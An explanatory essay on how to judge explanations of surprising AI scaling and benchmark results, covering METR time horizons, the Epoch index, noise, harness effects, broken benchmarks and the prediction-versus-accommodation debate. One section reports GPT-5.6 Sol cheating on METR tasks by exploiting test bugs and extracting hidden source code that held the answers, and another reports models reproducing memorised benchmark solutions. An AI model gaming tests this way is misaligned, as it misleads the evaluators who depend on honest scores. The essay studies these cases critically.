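# How to weigh new explanations of surprising AI scaling and evaluation results

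## What is a surprising AI result, and what does a framework add?

Developers and outside evaluators test each new AI model on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers, and plot the scores against time or the computing power used in training. Many of these plots have followed smooth lines for years, and people forecast by extending the lines. Sometimes a result falls far from the extended line. Explanations follow within days, often from people who did not expect the result either, and readers have to decide how much to believe each explanation.

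METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a recent example in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power that developers use for training) did not cause this. The result challenges the assumption that capability simply follows compute.

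An assumption like that belongs to a framework, which is a set of assumptions about what drives AI capability from which one can derive expected results. Readers need to know what the numbers measure before they can compare frameworks.

### Loss, time horizons and the capabilities index

Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts data that it has not seen. For a language model the data are text, the job is to guess the next word or piece of a word, and loss is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. A scaling law relates loss to the resources behind the model. In its simplest form it reads

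L = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is a floor, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) identifies with the entropy of natural text, the part of the next word that no predictor could guess. The constant a sets the size of the excess above the floor, and b sets how quickly the excess shrinks as compute grows.

The exponent b is usually small. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, cite values from 0.07 to 0.35 across different kinds of task. Halving the excess takes about 7 times the compute at 0.35 and about 20,000 times at 0.07. Slopes also differ between experimental settings, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. The exponent can also depend on whether the fit includes the floor, E. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted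 loss against model size for six Pythia models, leaving out E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

Lower loss alone does not show which tasks a model can do, because loss is an average over a great deal of text. If long multiplication matters for one word in a million, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at it while the average barely moved, so two models with the same loss might differ completely on multiplication. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law in compute, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as loss falls. The weak hypothesis is easy to test, but they argue that nobody can falsify the strong one as it stands, because its supporters do not commit to which abilities will appear and when.

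Time horizons start from tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one second to 30 hours of skilled human work. They paid professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as human time grows, and for each model the team fitted an S-shaped logistic curve of success against the logarithm of that time:

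P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For a model with h of two hours and β of 1, the predicted chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable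 with its current tasks, which is one of several sources of measurement noise.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and found a nearly straight line: the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). "We definitely weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend," Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in an article carried by The Indian Express.

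The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it possible to compare old and new models, which often have no informative test in common because benchmarks become too easy within months or years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then fitted all these values together so that the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

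Epoch AI, which publishes the index, sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In a worked example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model at 140 should score 25% on the benchmark ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a shallower slope, the same ten-point difference raises the expected score from 39% to 59%. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, single values mean nothing in isolation, but differences between models and changes in the slope over time are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

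The figure of 1.9 refers to Anthropic's own version, the AECI. Both versions compress many skills into one number. Ho and colleagues say that capability is not really a single quantity and that they treat it as one for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the index implied, and worse on one that involved images. A fast-rising index could therefore reflect fast progress in a few skills that developers care about.

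### Curves, decompositions and mechanisms

A claimed explanation of one of these numbers may be a fitted curve, a decomposition into causes, or a mechanism, and these deserve different amounts of credit.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is an example of explaining a result with a fitted curve. It tried eight curve shapes on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) and one for all others. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This describes a speed-up well but doesn't identify its cause. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers used more compute when models answered, relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, and had models produce written reasoning. Several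 curves may also fit the same data. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

A decomposition divides a total among causes. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, rules out faster growth in training compute and attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research. Any such division depends on an assumption about how the inputs combine. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a survey in which Anthropic's researchers put their productivity gain from the model Claude Mythos at about 4 times (geometric mean). He thinks this is too high, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain in labour productivity nearer 1.6 times. But research needs compute as well as labour, so progress may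 speed up by less than 1.6 times, and the size of the shortfall depends on the formula the analyst picks. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's division, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A mechanism has consequences outside the data that prompted it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) treats a model as a collection of discrete skills. Suppose the model learns the most commonly needed skills first, and the k-th most common skill matters for a share of text proportional to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rest, whose combined share is roughly proportional to n^−α. If n grows in proportion to model size, the excess loss falls as a power law in model size with exponent α.

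So far this only recovers a known curve, but the same assumptions also determine how loss falls with more data. If a model must see a skill a set number of times to learn it, then training on D words lets it learn roughly D^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the excess loss falls with exponent α/(α+1). *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) derives both exponents in one theorem. If an experimenter measures an exponent of 0.5 for model size, the exponent for data must be near 0.33, and if it isn't, something in the account is wrong.

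The power law alone would have been much weaker support. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) also derives one from the rarity of most patterns in data, by a somewhat different route, and there are surely other routes. A framework predicts the values of other quantities, which researchers can measure to test it, whereas a curve only extends one series of measurements.

### Prediction, retrodiction and accommodation

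It also matters whether people connected a framework to a result before or after they knew the result. A prediction is a result that a framework implies and that someone states before it is known. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to predict that AI would reach a time horizon of more than one month of human work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, but checking it will require longer tasks than METR now has.

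A retrodiction concerns a result that people already knew but did not use to build the framework. In an example from the same paper, the team took the trend for models from 2023 to 2025, excluding very short tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. The older models had been public for years, but the team did not use them to calculate the 2023 to 2025 trend.

In an accommodation, the result helped to build or adjust the framework that now explains it. Epoch AI's pair of lines is an example. Epoch AI proposed the split in April 2026, well after the first reasoning models had been scored, and estimated both slopes from those scores. It did test each curve on later data that it had held back from the fitting, which is a real safeguard, but it already knew that reasoning models had done well. Philosophers disagree about whether the order of events matters in itself or only as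 a sign of something else.

### Surprise needs a stated expectation

The METR result of November 2026 surprised some people and not others. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found it unsurprising and was puzzled that METR's own team had not expected it. By the same account, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic had already put the figure at 1.5 or more in the document it published with its model Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. If all these numbers measure the same thing, which is not certain, then METR's figure of 1.9 was well above Greenblatt's forecast but required only a modest revision from a reader of Anthropic's document. A result is surprising only relative to an expectation, and that expectation has to be on record because almost anyone can feel afterwards that they saw the result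 coming.

Surprising results also differ in shape, which limits the explanations worth considering. Sometimes a single result is off the trend. OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes, was so far above METR's long-run trend line that chance scatter would rarely produce the gap (p = 0.006). It could have been an unusually good model or the start of a steeper trend, and nobody could tell which from o3 alone.

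A change of slope takes longer to establish. *METR Time Horizons* reports that in 2025 METR suggested, based on six data points, that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. An update in January 2026, with more models and longer tasks, supported the faster rate. Thezvi grants that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos and growth at the old rate otherwise, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters because one unusually large training run could explain a jump, while a lasting change of slope needs a cause that keeps operating.

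The third shape is a reversal of direction. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers worked with and without AI tools. The developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but measurements showed that they had been 19% slower. In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that newer models, unlike those of early 2025, do speed developers up. The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. METR (2026) explained in an update the same month that many developers now refuse to work without AI and so stay out of the study, which leaves the data "only very weak evidence" on how much has changed. Anyone who explained the original slowdown by, say, the time it takes to check AI-written code now has to explain why that time no longer outweighs the time saved.

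Now suppose that a result like METR's comes out on a Thursday. Framework B, which researchers have used for years, ties progress to training compute. Compute growth has not sped up, so B gave a doubling of the pace a low probability. The next Thursday somebody publishes framework A, in which AI systems that help with research bring forward the next AI systems. A explains the new result and B does not. How much more should a reader believe A than B? (The week's delay is imaginary. Ho and colleagues were already discussing the idea of such a feedback in 2025, which counts in its favour.)

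B's failure is evidence against it no matter who points it out. A has not yet been tested, because its author knew the answer while writing and could have tuned the strength of the feedback until 1.9 came out. If the pace had halved, some other essay would have explained that, and readers would be discussing that essay instead. A may still be true, since people often notice a cause only after it has begun to act. But it would deserve much more confidence if its author also predicted a number that nobody had yet measured, such as how much smaller the acceleration should be at a company whose researchers have only weaker models.

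## How can you tell whether the surprise is real?

Before comparing frameworks A and B, a reader should ask whether the surprising result would hold up under a second measurement, a different scoring rule or a corrected test. If the result is only a measurement error, there is nothing for either framework to explain, even if one fits the data well. Often there is a real change, but it is smaller than the headline figure.

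### Noise

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR put its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. That was twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But METR's interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

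The interval is so wide because METR needs both easy tasks that a model solves and hard ones that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a human 16 hours or more. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

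How much should such a measurement change the view of a reader who trusted the trend? In METR's January 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours, and horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, or 0.56 of a doubling, so the trend implies a horizon of about 7.8 hours for Opus 4.6. Its measured horizon of 12 hours is 0.61 doublings higher.

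The noise is easiest to handle in doublings too. From 5 to 66 hours is 3.7 doublings, and a 95% interval for a bell-shaped error spans about 3.9 standard deviations, so the measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings. The reader also has to decide how widely the true horizons of new models scatter around the trend. Suppose that this standard deviation is 0.5 doublings, which puts about two thirds of models within a factor of 1.4 of the trend. The best estimate then moves from the trend towards the measurement by the fraction

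w = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.22

and 0.22 of 0.61 doublings is about 0.13 doublings, or 10%. The best estimate is therefore about 8.6 hours, not 12. Statisticians call this shrinkage. When a measurement is much noisier than the thing it measures, most of a surprising gap is probably noise.

The answer depends on the assumptions. The interval extends further above 12 hours than below it, so the true value could be much higher. More importantly, the models are tested on the same tasks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a critical post, a defender of METR's measurements wrote that the wide intervals come largely from uncertainty about the task suite, and that differences between models are generally significant. If the tasks suit AI systems, the estimates for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 will be too high, and part of the error cancels when one compares the two.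 If the unshared error were only 0.5 doublings, w would be one half and the best estimate would be 9.7 hours.

Shrinkage matters most for the results that attract explanations. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which a model has exactly an 80% chance of success on every task. An evaluator lets it try each task ten times and labels a task "reliable" if at least nine attempts succeed. About 38% of the tasks earn the label, and the model's average success rate on them is 93% in those ten attempts. If the model tries the same tasks again, the rate falls back to 80%, because the labeled tasks were no easier than the others and the model had just been lucky on them.

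People select AI results in much the same way. Developers and evaluators publish many scores, and people write about the ones that stand out. A score usually stands out because of both real ability and luck, so the results that new frameworks explain are exaggerated on average. A framework that matches a published score exactly has probably fit some of the luck too. Testing the model on new tasks helps, because luck on the old ones doesn't carry over.

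### Scoring and modelling choices

METR's interval reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. It does not reflect the analyst's own choices, which can also matter a great deal. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a mistake, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes. Besides fitting the logistic curve of success against task length, the procedure penalised steep curves. This made the curves slightly too flat. For a strong model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the horizon came out too long. Fixing the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which at a doubling time of 131 days is about six weeks of progress. (The 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in the example above dates from before the fix, so the trend value may be slightly high.)

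Even without mistakes, the curve can give a lower horizon for better results. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on trivial tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve extends further at the long end, where the suite has few tasks to constrain it.

| Method for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
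|---|---|
| METR's corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Correction for noisy human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for noisy times | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' time horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one on which Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems. If that is right, anyone who explains the result as a general leap in capability would be mistaking a strength in one kind of task for a broad improvement.

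The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, for the same reason that Lijo's selected tasks looked too reliable, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise, saw the horizon rise, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It warns readers not to rely on the resulting numbers. Still, most of the reasonable alternatives it tried lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, though the estimates stayed inside the interval.

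The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, was about what counts as a success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the horizon is 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). If it excludes them, the horizon is 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). If it counts them as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours.

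The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that corresponds to about 20 months of progress at the earlier doubling rate. None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right, and METR considers none of the resulting numbers robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer key as software skill. Discarding such attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

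METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible, but the judgment relies partly on the trend, so nobody should later cite it as new evidence for the trend.

### The test harness

A language model needs a harness to play a game or edit a file. The harness is the software that shows the model the task, keeps the history and carries out the model's actions. The same model can score very differently in two different harnesses.

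ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, even though OpenAI credits it with solving long-open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Someone who didn't know about the harness could easily have explained the low score with a theory about the model, for example that language models can reason but cannot learn from experience.

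OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also reports a large effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long histories, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

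Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Press reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it did too. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is 55 points rather than 92. That rise is still surprising, but an explanation that attributes all 92 points to a change inside the model overlooks the effect of the different harness.

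### Faulty test items

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. After rapid early gains, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, which might have meant that coding ability was levelling off.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, in one case requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

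That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would have scored about 84%, so the leading models, at 80.9%, had almost no room left to improve. This ceiling would have produced a slowdown even without another cause, such as a shortage of training data.

Another fault, called contamination, pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions are public, so models can be trained on them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. The score therefore reflected a mixture of ability, memory and unfair marking that could vary between models.

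OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check had marked 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers had marked 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The estimates may differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too lenient.

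If OpenAI is about right that 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. At least 10 of the 80 points must then have come from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. Broken tasks can explain at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, but some of the rest may be suspect too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The models surely improved at coding over those eight months, but it is hard to say by how much.

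### METR's developer trial

The most discussed surprise of 2025 came from watching people work, so better test items would not have settled it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR's randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They listed 246 tasks that needed doing on these projects, typically of about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

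The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and specialists in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers were 19% slower with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they felt they had been 20% faster.

When Lijo re-analysed the public data, he exactly reproduced the developers' 19% slowdown with AI. That figure describes how much longer a typical task took. The total hours they spent rose by 24%, or by 34% without an adjustment for the tasks with AI happening to be somewhat longer. With a method designed for as few as 16 people, the interval around the 19% runs from −0.2% to 41.6%, so it just includes no effect. The slowdown is likely but not certain. It is much more certain that the results contradict the forecasts, because even the most favourable end of that interval is far from a saving of 20%, let alone 39%.

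So there was something to explain, and Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They had recordings of the developers' screens, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five causes:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The slowdown was larger on tasks that they knew better.
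- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The evidence was mixed or missing for nine others, including time spent waiting for the AI, a tendency to write more code than the task needed, and too little skill with the tools. Six looked unlikely, including outdated models, cheating, and the choice of statistical method. Becker and colleagues warn that all this is speculative, since with 20 candidate causes and 16 developers, some causes will appear to fit by chance.

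Commentators proposed other explanations, some of which were easy to test. One was that the developers worked extra hard without AI in order to beat it. The effect should then have faded as the novelty wore off, but the newsletter Second Thoughts notes that it did not. Another was that the developers barely used the AI, but that could only explain a missing gain, not a loss. One participant, Ruby, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, described drifting off to social media while the AI worked and staying there long after it had finished. That sounds plausible, and the recordings show somewhat more idle time with AI, but Ruby added that this was much less true of his work in the trial.

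The most popular alternative explanation was a learning curve. The software engineer Simon Willison suspected that AI tools slow people down until they have learned to use them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* supports this with the only developer who had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked 38% faster with AI. This is a sample of one, and *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) reports that a footnote about a second developer, added after publication, complicates even this evidence.

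Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, made a better objection in a reply to Willison. Some earlier studies found that AI sped up developers who had no more experience with their tools, so a learning curve doesn't explain why this trial came out differently. The forecasters hadn't overlooked inexperience either. A reply to *On METR's AI coding RCT* points out that they predicted a large gain even though they thought only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before (the true figure was 44%).

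A second trial could have helped choose between these explanations. METR (2026) began one in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and the returning developers' interval slightly overlaps the one from the first trial.

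The larger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did participate told METR that they held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience. Developers who ran AI agents in the background while working on something else also struggled to report how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimate, but calls the signal unreliable.

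If the returning developers really did speed up, lasting features of the work, such as the size of the projects and how well developers know them, cannot be the whole explanation, because these developers still had their expertise. The results for newly recruited developers also seem to count against explanations of this kind. METR recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI should have helped more if these explanations were right, but their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers'. This evidence is weak because the intervals are wide and there was so much selection.

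The explanation that the AI was unreliable has held up better. Before the second trial, Becker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that more reliable systems could speed up developers in the same setting. The size of the codebases and the developers' familiarity with them may still have mattered, by making the errors of early-2025 models slow developers down more.

Over-optimism explains why developers used tools that slowed them down, but not why the tools had that effect. This over-optimism may well persist. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between developers' beliefs and the measurements, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

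The learning curve also remains a possible explanation, but only because the returning developers gained months of practice while the models improved, so their results can't separate the two effects. Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that code submissions per developer roughly doubled at a company that pushed its programmers to double their output, and that the gain grew as developers accumulated experience with AI. But the estimated effect of adopting AI shrinks under stricter statistical methods, and submissions are an uncertain measure of productivity because AI can lead people to split the same work into more pieces. A cleaner test would give current tools to experienced developers who have hardly used AI. They should work faster immediately if unreliable models caused the original slowdown, but more slowly at first if the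 cause was a steep learning curve.

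## Does it matter whether a framework predicted the result or was built to fit it?

Suppose a surprising result has survived checks like these, and two frameworks both imply it. One author published a year before the measurement and the other a week after. Most readers would trust the earlier author more, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers would give them much weight.

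Philosophers call Whewell's side predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if somebody built the theory to fit it. Many of them now count a result that fits the theory as a prediction if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if the result was already known, so their use of "prediction" also covers retrodictions.

### Reasons to favour predictions

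*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) uses a thought experiment in which two people predict that the 100th toss of an apparently normal coin will be heads. The first person watches 99 tosses, reads the results back and then adds the prediction. The chance of heads still seems to be about one half. The second person writes down all 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 tosses come out exactly as written. Heads on the 100th toss then seems almost certain, even though both people have made the same claim about the same tosses and the same 99 results support it.

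Someone guessing would get all 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts. Even a reader who thought that only one person in a trillion can somehow foresee tosses should conclude that the second person can, because guessing all 99 correctly is even less likely. The first person's 99 correct results are no evidence that she can predict the next toss, because reading back a record takes no foresight.

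Maher proves a version of this for the simple case in which a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance. The proof requires that the reader be unsure how reliable the method is, and that the request for a prediction give no information about the answer. For example, if an experimenter already knows all the tosses and asks for predictions only when the last one was tails, a guesser's perfect record so far is no reason to expect heads.

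Maher thinks chemists reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 the table held 62 elements, and Mendeleev claimed that three gaps in it belonged to undiscovered elements. Chemists were sceptical until one of them discovered gallium, which matched his description. After the discovery of scandium they expected the third element too, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal four years before anyone found it. If only the number of fitting elements had mattered, adding two to the existing 62 should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

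Historians and philosophers dispute this story. *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, by Eric Scerri and John Worrall, finds little support for it and argues that accommodating evidence counted as much as predicting it, notably in the case of argon, a gas Mendeleev had not foreseen. The historian Stephen Brush also found several episodes in physics in which it seems to have made no difference to scientists whether the theory or the evidence came first. In any case, how chemists reacted in the 1870s is weak evidence about how people should reason.

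Peter Lipton defends predictivism by arguing that theorists who already know a result may fudge, meaning they force a theory to fit by adding something that doesn't belong in it. For example, chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A reader can reject that addition without knowing when it was proposed. But Lipton argues that scientists are bad at judging how natural their own additions are, so they could miss a less obvious fudge. Knowing that a theorist built a theory to fit a result is therefore a reason to suspect fudging, whereas a theorist who didn't know the result couldn't have fudged the theory to fit it.

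Framework A, which includes feedback from AI systems to AI research, can easily be adjusted to fit a known result. Its author can choose how strong the feedback is, how much a shortage of computing power holds the research back, and how long a better model takes to affect the work. Each choice may look reasonable even if the author made all of them with METR's figure of 1.9 in mind.

Deborah Mayo instead asks whether the theory has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. One of her examples is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If there were 200 such comparisons and no real connections, about ten would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold. A researcher who picks out those ten and explains them has not tested anything, because chance alone would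 have produced something to explain.

Yet Mayo denies that building a hypothesis from data always makes the test worthless. If a teacher adds up a class's exam scores and divides by the number of pupils, she has built her claim about the average entirely from the data. A claim built this way will always fit the scores, but it will also be true, because if the average were different, she would have calculated a different number.

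METR's figure of 1.9 resembles the class average. METR built it from benchmark scores, which is not a flaw. The claim that AI-assisted research caused the speed-up is more like the explanation of nail-biting, because someone could have chosen a feedback strength that gave 1.9 even if training compute had been the true cause.

### Reasons to ignore the dates

Opponents of predictivism argue that neither a theory's implications nor the observations depend on when someone proposed the theory. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, asks whether people should believe general relativity less if someone had proposed it only after astronomers had seen starlight bend near the Sun. The equations and the photographs would be the same. Predictivism also seems to reward ignorance. A theorist should normally use all the available evidence, but a predictivist would apparently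 give her more credit if she had not known some of it.

John Maynard Keynes thought predictions seem special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason adds to the support from the data. He thought that proposing a hypothesis first adds no support if it was only a guess.

Colin Howson turned this into an argument about starting probabilities. Suppose two frameworks are equally plausible. One implies the result, while the other has an adjustable constant that its author sets using the result. The adjusted version claims more than the framework alone, so it must be less probable. If framework A allows ten equally likely feedback strengths and only one gives an acceleration near 1.9, the version with that strength starts with a tenth of A's probability. It is therefore less probable than an equally plausible rival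 to A that implies 1.9, regardless of whether the frameworks or the result came first.

Howson also has a counterexample to the most extreme form of predictivism, on which evidence gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Suppose someone draws a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 620 of the draws are black. The hypothesis that about 62% of the tickets are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Dellsén (2025) adds, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, that on the extreme view a successful theory would lose all its support if a theorist revised it to cover one more observation, because the new version was designed to fit all the observations. Douglas and Magnus (2013) note in *State of the field* that predictivists now largely accept that evidence gives some support to a theory built to fit it.

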